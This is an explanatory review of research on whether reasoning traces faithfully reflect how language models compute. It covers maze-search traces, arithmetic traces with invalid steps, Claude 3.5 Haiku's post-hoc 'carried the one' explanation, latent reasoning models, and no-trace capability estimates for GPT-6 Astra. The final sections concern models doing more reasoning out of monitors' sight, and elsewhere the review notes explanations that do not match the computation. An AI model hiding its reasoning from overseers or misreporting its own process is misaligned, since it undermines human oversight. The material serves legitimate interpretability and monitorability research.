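| | Swapped | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
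| | Swapped | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

None of the swapped models' traces was valid. Most began by exploring a cell that wasn't the start, or ran into a wall. But the swapped models usually did at least as well as the ones with correct traces, and sometimes far better. Among the random-walls models, the largest gap was on drunkard's-walk mazes, a type unfamiliar to both, where the swapped model scored 95.4% and the one with correct traces scored 62.1%. When the researchers repeated the training from different random starting weights, the gap shrank but was still large, at 87.8% to 66.3%.

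For these swapped models, the trace doesn't explain the path, because it describes a search of a different maze from the one the model was asked to solve.

Why such traces help is less clear. They raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10% to 83%, but can't have done so by providing information about the particular maze. The extra tokens may give the network more room to compute. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, note that each additional token slightly increases the available computation, whatever the token is. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which strings of dots worked as well as readable steps. Alternatively, writing out searches during training, even of the wrong maze, may teach a model how grids work.

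Stechly and colleagues also swapped only some of the traces, using 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy was high when all the traces were correct, dipped when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces, and rose again when all were swapped. They infer that a model benefits from traces being consistent rather than meaningful.

### Rewarding only the path

After training the models by imitation, Stechly and colleagues trained them further by reinforcement learning on 10,000 new mazes, with the method DeepSeek had used for R1. The reward depended only on the path, not on the trace.

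Accuracy rose in both families. The Wilson model with correct traces went from 79.9% to 89.6% on Wilson mazes, and the share of its correct paths that had valid traces rose slightly, from 97.1% to 98.2%. (The paper gives two slightly different starting figures, and the earlier table uses the other one.) The swapped Wilson model reached 99.5% accuracy with no valid traces.

On random-walls mazes, rewarding correct answers made the model's traces a much worse record of a search, even though it had first been trained to imitate correct traces. Its share of correct paths rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. As a share of all responses, correct paths with valid traces therefore fell from about 46% to 39%, while correct paths with invalid traces rose from about 11% to 50%.

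The types of error also changed. Across the five maze types, unparseable traces fell from 31% of responses to 22%, while traces whose first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list rose from 18% to 40%. The increase could mean that the model was exploring nonsensical cells, or that it had stopped writing some "create" lines, in which case the cells it closed might still be sensible. The checker treats both cases the same way.

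It is unclear why trace validity was preserved in one family but not the other. The difference shows that rewarding correct answers does not always ruin traces, but also that it can't be relied on to repair them.

### The case against calling them thoughts

Stechly and colleagues conclude that correct traces are not necessary for good performance and that insisting on them may mislead people. Several of the same researchers go further in a position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues, which argues that calling these tokens "thoughts" is wishful, has little evidence behind it, gives users false confidence and leads researchers into unproductive projects. The claim about false confidence draws on studies of how people rate traces, which a later section covers. The paper counts attempts to measure a model's effort by the length of its trace among the unproductive projects. In the maze study, trace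 length closely followed the difficulty of familiar mazes, but this relation disappeared on unfamiliar ones.

They suggest thinking of a trace as text that a model adds to its own prompt. If T is the task and PA the added text, the text is useful when:

P(the model solves T, given T + PA) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

Under this idea, the added text doesn't have to make sense to a person. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that meaningless strings can get a model to ignore its safety training, so text can clearly affect a model without being readable. They call the idea speculative, and it is also compatible with the view they oppose, because a sound derivation would satisfy the inequality too.

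In Quanta Magazine, Subbarao Kambhampati compares the process to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the words hardly matter as long as they help you remember. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees. He says that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone can read the chain of thought behind the company's proof on the unit distance problem. But according to Quanta, OpenAI released a rewritten summary, which can't settle what the original tokens did.

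The position paper's title calls on researchers to stop anthropomorphizing, but its claim is more careful. It argues that the tokens can have a meaning people can interpret but need not, and that any such meaning might be a "fortuitous coincidence" of the training data. It also exempts tool calls, the instructions a model sends to other programs, because those programs have to be able to use them. Claire's Python program would be exempt for the same reason.

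### Does the swap show that models ignore their traces?

The swapped models prove that a model can find the right path without a valid trace. This supports the careful version of the claim, but it doesn't show that a model with valid traces ignores them. Swapping the training data produces a different model, which may solve mazes in a different way. Similarly, if someone learned to do sums in their head while reciting a poem, we wouldn't conclude that people who do sums on paper ignore what they have written.

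Results from the partly swapped models suggest that the content of a trace affected their answers. When half of the training traces were swapped, 61.8% of the paths on Wilson mazes were correct, and 81.2% of those had valid traces, so about 50% of all responses were correct with a valid trace and 12% were correct with an invalid one. If the model wrote a trace of the right maze half the time, as in its training examples, then nearly all of those traces led to the correct path, compared with fewer than a quarter of the others. The same calculation gives 73% against 39% for the model with a quarter of its traces swapped, and 73% against 56% for the one with three quarters swapped. These are estimates, since the models may not have copied the proportions in their training data, but there should be no such gap if the content made no difference. Reliance on the content would also explain the dip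 in accuracy, because a model that has learned to rely on its trace will go wrong when the trace is about another maze.

Small models trained only on mazes may not resemble the ones people use. Stechly and colleagues began to address this by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a language model already trained on ordinary text, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A* steps written in English. The model trained on correct traces did better than the one trained on swapped traces on all five maze types. The difference was largest on depth-first mazes, where they scored 99.3% and 76.6%. On the three maze types without loops, whenever the model trained on correct traces found a correct path, its trace was also valid.

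Stechly and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with the others, because the model trained on swapped traces still did far better than the untrained one, which solved about 1% of Wilson mazes. But training on paths alone gave 99.7% on Wilson mazes and beat swapped traces on four of the five maze types, so the swapped traces brought almost no benefit in this model. Correct traces helped a great deal on depth-first mazes, but on drunkard's-walk mazes they gave 53.4%, compared with 61.5% for paths alone. Stechly and colleagues suggest that Qwen's earlier training may have included maze problems, which could explain why paths alone worked so well.

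The result may not carry over to other tasks either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) found that with swapped traces, accuracy in arithmetic stayed at 82% on familiar problems but was only 16–20% on harder ones. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed also accepted that failures of smaller models may not apply to the newest systems.

Another difficulty with using validity as the measure is that an invalid trace may still contain information the model uses. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. A program could add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. A checker would mark every entry wrong, yet the program could not continue without them. Levy and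 colleagues also compare a model to a person who loses all memory every ten seconds and can leave only one word at a time on a whiteboard, where the words have to be useful to that person but an outsider may misread them.

The swapped models probably didn't work this way before reinforcement learning, because their training didn't encourage them to encode the right maze in a trace of the wrong one. It is more plausible for the random-walls model after reinforcement learning, when its traces could change in any way that improved the path. Its invalid traces might be shorthand or padding, and the checker's results don't show which.

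A more direct experiment would not change the training. One could take the model trained on correct traces, replace a valid trace it has written for one maze with a valid trace for another, and see which path it writes next. If it still gave the right path for the maze in the prompt, it could solve that maze without the trace. If it followed the other maze's path into a wall, the trace would have determined the answer.

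## Grade-school arithmetic: correct answers with invalid steps

A maze trace is a log of explored cells, but most people who read a trace expect an argument in which each step supports the next. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) created iGSM, a collection of problems for which a program can check that kind of trace too. The name comes from GSM8K, a well-known set of school word problems. A computer can generate any number of iGSM problems, and it records which quantities in each problem depend on which others.

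### Counting organs in a salt marsh

Puduppully and colleagues print a small example. In plainer English than the generator's, it reads:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
- How many organs does a salt marsh have?

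The arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. For example, 21 + 18 is 39, which becomes 16. This keeps the numbers small, so the difficulty lies in finding the right steps. The correct trace has five:

| Quantity | Step |
|---|---|
| Ilea in each manatee | w = 18 |
| Manatees in each salt marsh | A = 3 + w = 21 |
| Salivary glands in each manatee | Q = A = 21 |
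| Organs in each manatee | m = Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16 |
| Organs in each salt marsh | z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 14 |

The computer records the problem as a dependency graph, in which an arrow runs from each quantity to the ones calculated from it. For instance, arrows run from w and Q to m. The problem doesn't state m, so the model has to infer that ilea and salivary glands are both organs and add them up, while ignoring the information about walruses.

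A program checks a trace against this graph in four ways:

- Names: the trace must define every letter before using it.
- Dependencies: each step must use exactly the quantities that the graph prescribes.
- Arithmetic: every calculation must be right modulo 23.
- Final quantity: the trace must end with the quantity in the question.

Writing 21 × 16 = 15 would fail the arithmetic check. A subtler mistake is to write m = A + w instead of m = Q + w. A and Q are both 21, so m is still 16 and the final answer is still 14. But the step adds the manatees in a marsh to the ilea in a manatee, which makes no sense as a count of organs. The step fails the dependency check because the program compares the quantities as well as their values.

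The checker can pass a wrong step because it doesn't check how the step combines its quantities. One trace multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile. It passed because it used all the right quantities, but its answer was wrong. "Valid" is therefore a slightly weaker standard here than correct reasoning at every step.

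### The evidence for planning

Ye and colleagues trained small models, similar in design to OpenAI's GPT-2, from scratch on problems that took at most 15 operations. The salt marsh problem takes five. Even if differences in numbers and names are ignored, problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion solution patterns, far too many for models of this size to memorize. The models solved about 99% of new problems with 15 operations and more than three quarters of those with 23, which were longer than any in training. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the answer were right.

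The solutions also almost always left out every quantity the question didn't need, such as the walruses. The model can't delete a step after writing it, so it has to select the needed quantities as it writes. Ye and colleagues took these omissions as a sign that the model plans ahead.

They then looked for the plan inside the network with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property from a model's internal activity. Before the model wrote any steps, a probe predicted which quantities the answer would need with 99.8% accuracy on problems with 15 operations and 94.7% on problems with 23. Probes of an untrained network did worse. In more than half of the cases where a model's solution included an unneeded quantity, the probe had classified that quantity as needed.

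This is good evidence that the models had learned more than templates. A probe shows only that information is present in the network, not that the model uses it. Use is more likely here because the probe's errors match the model's errors. But the probes provide little evidence about the written trace, since a model could plan well and still write a wrong step.

### Right answers with wrong steps

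Ye and colleagues gave credit only for fully correct solutions, so their scores did not measure how often a right answer came with a wrong step. In September 2026, Puduppully and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the maze study, repeated the training and scored answers and traces separately. They used 4,096 test problems at each difficulty level.

| Operations | Correct answers | Share of these with an invalid trace | Share of those invalid traces that pass the surface checks |
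|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% | 63.2% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

On familiar problems, almost all correct answers came with a valid trace. On the hardest problems, nearly a third of the correct answers came with an invalid trace, even though the model was trained only on valid ones.

The surface checks use only the trace. They test whether it is well formed, its letters are defined and its arithmetic is correct. At 23 operations, 384 of the 750 invalid traces passed all of these checks. To find the mistake in one of them, a reader would have to compare the trace with the problem step by step. Many readers would miss even simpler mistakes, and AI judges do miss them. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) reports that three AI judges accepted 92% to 98% of mathematical solutions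 that contained a planted wrong number but ended with the right answer. The judges accepted the unaltered solutions at the same rates.

The share of correct answers with invalid traces can be lower than 31.6%. Ye and colleagues' model gave a correct answer with a valid trace on 76.8% of the problems with 23 operations, compared with 39.7% in the repeat, so no more than about 23% of the original model's correct answers can have had invalid traces. Puduppully and colleagues found that accuracy could differ by ten percentage points between two runs of the same recipe, which may explain part of the repeat's shortfall. But the share of correct answers with invalid traces was similar in all three of their runs, at 29% to 32%, and training for twice as long hardly changed it.

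#### How the answer survives

Most of the wrong steps that passed the surface checks didn't change the final answer, because of a coincidence in the numbers. In 377 traces at 23 operations, a step used the wrong quantity. In 234 of them, the step still gave the right value, as in the example with A and Q. In another such problem, a stork has 7 more of something than an owl has organs. The trace added 7 to the owl's cells instead, which gave the same value because the owl had zero organs and zero cells. In another 119 of the 377 traces, the step gave a wrong value, but the trace later multiplied it by zero.

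Zeros are very common in iGSM because any product that includes a zero is also zero, and the answer to about 15% of the problems is zero. With more varied numbers, some of these wrong steps would have led to wrong answers. The model's measured accuracy would have been lower, but its correct answers would have been better evidence of valid reasoning.

These traces are invalid, but they may still have produced the answers. None of the 750 contained an arithmetic error, and in the printed examples that pass the surface checks, the answer is the number on the last line. The model may really have added 7 to the number of cells. In that case, the trace would faithfully explain how the model reached its answer, including a mistake that happened not to change it.

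Other traces suggest the opposite. In one, the model multiplied by q, which stood for 13, but substituted 0 for it. The step should have used a different quantity, whose correct value was 0, but the model never calculated that quantity in the trace. As with the hypotenuse that changed from 16 to 13, the number did not come from the written steps. The model may have calculated it without writing it down, or it may have guessed.

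Puduppully and colleagues checked whether traces were valid derivations, and they say they did not measure faithfulness. They note that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

### Leaving out what the question does not need

Puduppully and colleagues also questioned whether minimal solutions show planning. Ye and colleagues had trained their models only on minimal solutions, so the models might have picked up the habit from the examples. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, and it learned to do the same. On problems with 15 operations, it computed about 2.5 unneeded quantities per trace, almost all of those available. Only 40% of its traces were minimal, compared with 99.9% for the model trained only on minimal solutions.

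This shows that a model copies the style of its training data. That is a weak objection, because a model that has learned to write minimal solutions still has to work out what each new problem needs. The non-minimal model was less accurate than the ordinary model at 15 operations (86.5% against 98.8%) but, surprisingly, more accurate at 23 (68.7% against 58.0%), perhaps because its longer training traces had prepared it for longer problems.

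Their other test is more informative. In every training problem, the question is about the end of the chain, the one quantity that nothing else depends on. A model could therefore produce minimal solutions by always working towards the end of the chain, whatever the question was. To check whether a model was doing this, Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of a problem and changed the question, as Ye and colleagues had done. If the question about the salt marsh becomes "How many salivary glands does a manatee have?", the model can stop at Q and skip the last two steps.

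On problems with 20 operations, changing the question raised the share of correct answers whose traces contained an unneeded quantity from 0.4% to 3.7%. In a version with more irrelevant sentences, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unneeded quantities the model computed belonged to the chain leading to the original question, though only 18% to 28% of the available unneeded quantities did.

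Puduppully and colleagues go further than their figures support when they conclude that minimality comes from how the questions are posed. A model that always worked towards the end of the chain would have added unneeded steps to almost every trace with a changed question. This one added them to fewer than one in ten, so it evidently took account of the question most of the time, with a bias towards the kind of question it had trained on. Still, a minimal trace is weaker evidence of planning than it first seemed, because the usual test can't distinguish planning from a habit of working towards the end of the chain.

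### Swapped and shuffled traces

As in the maze study, Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that belonged to other problems. They also trained models on damaged traces, in which they scrambled all the tokens in the first 10% of sentences into one unreadable block and left the remaining sentences unchanged. Because they always scrambled whole sentences, the "10%" version destroyed 21% of the tokens. The table gives the share of correct answers.

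| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

None of the models with shuffled or swapped traces ever wrote a valid trace, but the reasons for their scores are very different.

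The swapped model scored 81.7% largely because most problems in the first column are short. It solved nearly all the problems with up to four operations but only 30% of those with eleven. On the hardest problems it scored 17.4%, while answering zero every time would have scored about 15%. It also did slightly worse than the model that wrote no trace, so the swapped traces didn't help. Two printed examples suggest why. For a problem about the bones of a shark, the model wrote three steps about canned peas and canned broth, all equal to zero, and then the correct answer, 11. For a problem about newts, it wrote the same three steps with different letters. Puduppully and colleagues call such a trace "pure ritual", which is an accurate description of these two examples.

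The shuffled traces, by contrast, seem to have carried information. With 10% shuffled, the model matched the one trained on correct traces at every level. With 30% shuffled, it did worse, but at 15 operations it still got 74.9% right, three times as many as without a trace.

The examples show how this could work. In one, the first readable step after the scrambled block begins with 13 as the value of B. The block never properly defines B, but 13 is correct, and the model went on to reach the correct answer. In another, the model used 5 instead of 19 in its first readable step. Both numbers appear in the block. Every later calculation was right, but the mistake carried through and the model answered 19 instead of 10.

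A checker rejects both traces at the first line, but the model may still be using their contents, as with the altered Catalan numbers that Levy and colleagues describe. In the second example, the readable steps lead to the model's answer.

### Why swapped traces worked in mazes

One model that Stechly and colleagues trained on swapped traces did much better on unfamiliar mazes than its counterpart trained on correct traces. The arithmetic results show no comparable advantage for swapped traces. Neither study tested why the results differed, so the explanations that follow are conjecture.

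Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two studies made their problems harder in different ways. The unfamiliar mazes had a new layout but the same 30-by-30 grid, while the harder arithmetic needed more steps, each dependent on earlier ones. A network passes information from its lower layers to its higher ones, and the results can return to the lower layers only as written tokens. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses this to calculate a limit on how many sequential operations a model can perform without writing anything readable. A trace about canned peas can't pass on the number of manatees, so the swapped model would have to do the whole calculation within that limit.

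This is plausible, but the limit does not prove it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the limit at about 4,500 elementary operations for the smallest model they examined, which is enough in principle for 23 sums. The arithmetic models probably failed well below their theoretical limit, because they had not learned to do so much in one pass.

Research on meaningless "filler" text fits the same explanation. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small models to write rows of dots before answering. With the dots, a model could learn to tell whether any three items in a list added up to zero, which it could not learn without them. In this task, the model can check many pairs at once, one at each dot. In theory, dots do not help with problems that must be solved one step at a time, whereas *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024)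 shows that meaningful steps do. If a network can examine many parts of a maze at once, an irrelevant trace might give it space to do so.

Larger models can use such space without special training. When Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, added filler dots to short systems of equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61%. They found the intermediate results in the model's internal activity at the dots. When they replaced that activity with activity from another problem, the model became much more likely to give the other problem's answer. The layout of the results looked more like the model's usual single pass spread over more positions than like a written derivation. A swapped maze trace might work the same way, with words about the wrong maze and internal activity about the right one, but Stechly and colleagues did not examine their models' internal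 activity.

The form of the answer may also matter. A path through a maze is a long series of moves, and the model can use each move it has written to find the next. The answer to an iGSM problem is a single number, so it can't include partial results. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because a maze model trained on paths alone solved only 10% of the familiar mazes.

The arithmetic models also trained on more examples, roughly 51 million problems compared with the 500,000 mazes Stechly and colleagues used. If writing out searches mainly teaches a model how grids work, it would help most when examples are scarce. With so many arithmetic problems, a model might learn to solve the short ones just as well without a trace.

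Stechly and colleagues tested models on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, but only models trained on correct traces. Running the same test on a model trained on swapped traces would help to decide between these explanations. If its accuracy fell to almost nothing while the other model kept some of its own, the number of steps would probably explain the difference between mazes and arithmetic. If its accuracy held up, that difference would need another explanation.

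## Addition inside Claude 3.5 Haiku: steps that are not written down

A few of the invalid arithmetic traces used a number that no written step had produced. The model had either guessed it or worked it out internally, and a program that checks only the text can't determine which. To find out, researchers have to examine the network itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One of its case studies examines how Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it answers straight away.

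### How an attribution graph works

A single neuron in a language model typically takes part in many unrelated tasks, so a list of active neurons explains little. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model, a second network that approximately reproduces the original model's activity using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.

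An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, which features influenced other features and the output. The researchers remove the weak connections, group related features and label each group based on the texts in which it is active. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method.

The introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Neither the prompt nor the answer mentions Texas, but the graph contains a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a shortcut that skips Texas.

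The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and switched on features for California, which they had found by replacing Dallas with Oakland in the prompt. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". This is like changing a step in a written trace to see whether the answer changes, except that the step is a pattern of activity rather than text.

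### Two paths to 95

To label the features involved in addition, Lindsey and colleagues recorded where each one was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One feature responded to the 200 sums in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Others responded to the approximate size of the numbers.

For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths, which run in parallel:

| What the features represent | Size path | Last-digit path |
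|---|---|---|
| One of the numbers | near 57 | ends in 9 |
| Both numbers | near 36 plus near 60 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| The sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

The labels for size are rough, so 59 counts as "near 57". The size path alone doesn't distinguish 95 from 92, and the last-digit path alone would fit 85 or 105 just as well. Together they point to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

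The last-digit path follows the exact rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. A person could write this rule as a formula, and a machine could check it. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to the addition table that people memorize for one-digit numbers. The size path is harder to put into symbols. Writing it as 36 + 60 = 96 would make it look more precise than it was and would not match the 92 in the graph.

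Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate result without writing it. Given (4 + 5) * 3, it answers 27. The features for 4 + 5 make it more likely to write "9", but other features detect that the expression continues, and Haiku multiplies the 9 by 3 instead.

### Carrying the one

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku for the sum in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The graph for this conversation contained the same two paths as before.

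Haiku's explanation is legible, plausible and valid, and it would pass any check of its arithmetic. Part of it is close to what Haiku did, since Haiku combined the 6 and the 9 to find the last digit. But neither path carries a 1. Instead, the rough estimate of the sum's size takes the place of carrying.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. That text was mostly written for people, who learn to carry the one. Haiku can therefore say that it carried the one even though it added in a different way.

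This is weaker evidence against traces than it may seem, because Haiku wrote the explanation after its answer and could not have used it to produce that answer. If the prompt had told Haiku to write out the column addition first, the 15 and the carried 1 would have been in its input when it answered, and it might well have used them. The result is closer to the experiment by Hao and colleagues, in which models gave unreliable accounts of answers they had already written.

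### Changing 1995 to 1998

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in text without a plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, one period started at minute 6, and earlier periods had lasted 38 to 39 minutes. The feature helped Haiku predict that the period would end at minute 45.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the feature on an academic citation, where Haiku had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. Counting 36 years from 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

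This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the last digit of Haiku's answer. The swap doesn't test the size path, though. It also doesn't show how Haiku recognized that a citation called for addition, which Lindsey and colleagues describe as a challenge for future work.

Attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. Even in those cases, they write that they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The graphs also don't explain how the model's attention selects the earlier tokens that pass information to the current one. When Haiku looks for the opposite of "small", a crucial step seems to work by redirecting attention, so the graph doesn't show it.

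An attribution graph can even contain a chain of influences that exists in the replacement model but not in Haiku, which Lindsey and colleagues call "mechanistic unfaithfulness". Researchers therefore have to test a graph before relying on it, as they would a written trace. The graph's advantage is that researchers can use it to make precise predictions, such as 1998, that an experiment can refute.

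### Models that never write their steps

Haiku's unwritten steps took place in a single pass through the network. Some experimental models, called latent reasoning models, make many passes without writing anything in between. After each pass, they feed their internal state, a long list of numbers, back in as input instead of choosing a token. This saves computation, and a list of numbers can carry more information than a word, but it leaves no trace to read.

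In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (April 2026), Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for symbolic steps in these states. They studied two training methods, Coconut and CODI, with two small models, GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B. Both methods start from written solutions. Coconut replaces the written steps with internal states one at a time during training, while CODI trains the latent model to match some of the internal activity of a model that writes its steps. Each latent model passed through six internal states before answering.

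Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the states mattered. On two sets of logic puzzles, one of them Saparov and He's invented-word puzzles, the latent models gave almost the same answers when the researchers cut off the internal steps entirely. Models trained to write their steps needed 47% to 98% of them. Earlier researchers had argued that latent models search many lines of reasoning in parallel on such puzzles. The models could still have searched while reading the question, but they didn't need the six states. On arithmetic word problems, the latent models did need some of their states, so the researchers looked for steps only there.

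#### Finding 30, 40 and 70

One problem is about Carmen, who takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku. How long do 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take? The known solution has three steps:

- 10 × 3 = 30
- 5 × 8 = 40
- 30 + 40 = 70

For each internal state, the researchers listed the ten tokens it most resembled. In one of the Coconut models, the top tokens included 30, then 40 in a later state, then 70. A program searched the test problems for this pattern, working backwards from the answer and requiring the numbers in each step to appear before its result.

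When the program could also take numbers from the question, it found a complete known solution in 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model. The researchers also looked for solutions to other problems of the same length and found one only 2% to 8% of the time, even with five tries, so the matches are not just coincidence.

However, without the numbers from the question, the rate for three of the four models fell to between 8% and 17%, because their states mostly contained intermediate results, not the numbers used to compute them. The states also rarely contained the operations, so the program ignored plus and times signs. It could find 10, 3 and 30 in the right order, but it could not detect that the model had multiplied.

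#### Changing the number of crosswords

The other search didn't need a known solution. For each state, a program took the top whole number and listed the calculations that could have produced it from earlier results or numbers in the question. It then changed one number in the question and checked whether the state changed to match. For example, if Carmen solves 6 crosswords instead of 3, the 30 should become 60.

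The program tried three such changes for each step. For the most interpretable model, Coconut with GPT-2, it found a complete sequence of steps for 93% of correct answers when it required one change per step to give the expected result, 84% when it required two, and 67% when it required all three. These figures come from 460 problems that met the method's requirements, including that every number be different and fit in a single token.

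The larger Coconut model did up to 49 percentage points worse, which puts it below half at the level of strictness where that gap occurred. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report verified steps for a majority of correct predictions in their abstract, but write "nearly a majority" in their discussion of the results.

An explanation would be most useful to an engineer when the answer is wrong, but both searches found less in those cases. The known solution appeared in only 24% to 36% of wrong answers, and a wrong solution was then more strongly present. For Coconut with GPT-2, the rate of verified steps was up to 62 points lower than for correct answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model may skip steps when it answers incorrectly.

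The test's design could also account for some of this, because the program considers only calculations that give exactly the number in the state. If a model multiplied 10 by 3 and got 40, the program would never propose 10 × 3 as the explanation. It can find a correct calculation that uses the wrong numbers, but not a miscalculation, even one that the model's states record accurately.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe say they haven't shown that the models use these steps. Changing the question and observing the state shows that the state depends on the number of crosswords. To show that the answer depends on the state, they would have to change the state and observe the answer, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the citation. Showing a causal chain from question to answer requires both kinds of evidence.

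Researchers can sometimes recover symbolic steps from inside a model, at least when the model is small and the problem is elementary arithmetic. These models had also trained on the kind of written solutions that the researchers looked for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that a model that learned latent reasoning from the start might not store its results in states that resemble words and numbers.

### Traces that continue after the answer is settled

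A model that writes a trace may settle on its answer well before the trace ends. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from their internal activity while the models were still writing. On easier questions that mainly require recall, the probes could identify the answer much earlier than a reader of the trace could, and the text continued as if the answer were still undecided. On difficult science questions, the answer emerged more gradually.

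Stopping the model once the probe was confident shortened traces by up to 80% on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the probe alone because it shows that the model did not need the rest of the text. But some of the apparent hesitation was meaningful, because passages where the model backtracked or had a sudden realization appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot.

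### How much a model can do without a trace

Researchers measure unwritten reasoning directly by making a model answer immediately and seeing how hard a problem it can solve. They express difficulty as the time a person would need to solve the problem. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) applies this measure to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. The researchers prompted Astra to give its answer as the first token and confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. They estimated that its time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. Before Astra, their median prediction was that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

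The estimate is shaky, as the researchers stress in the post. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, so the tests were too easy to show where it begins to fail. Fitting a curve to the 31 sets with short answers gave a horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers considered this curve somewhat uninformative because the tests lacked longer tasks, so they added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. When they instead left out the tasks Astra had mastered, they got about 9 minutes, which is probably too low.

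The horizon also depends on the required success rate. At 80%, it is only about a minute and a half in the version with the imaginary tasks.

Astra's scores on individual tasks don't depend on those assumptions. On competition mathematics, it got 77% right without a trace, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. The score rose from 63% to 100% on a task that requires following a chain of up to ten lookups, but only from 25% to 31% on Sudoku. Adding 500 meaningless counting tokens to the prompt raised the mathematics score by about another 12 points, so Astra, like DeepSeek V3 with its rows of dots, can use extra tokens that contain no readable steps.

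The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reached a similar conclusion on 2 December 2026. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. These figures are also estimates and cover only mathematics. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats the change as part of a wider decline in how well people can oversee AI systems. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe some of the decline as faster than they had anticipated.

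A student who takes forty minutes to solve a problem may spend most of that time looking for an idea that Astra remembers from its training text, or checking alternatives that a network can examine in parallel. We therefore can't infer the number of hidden steps from the student's time. A correct answer without a trace doesn't show whether Astra remembered the idea or examined alternatives in parallel.

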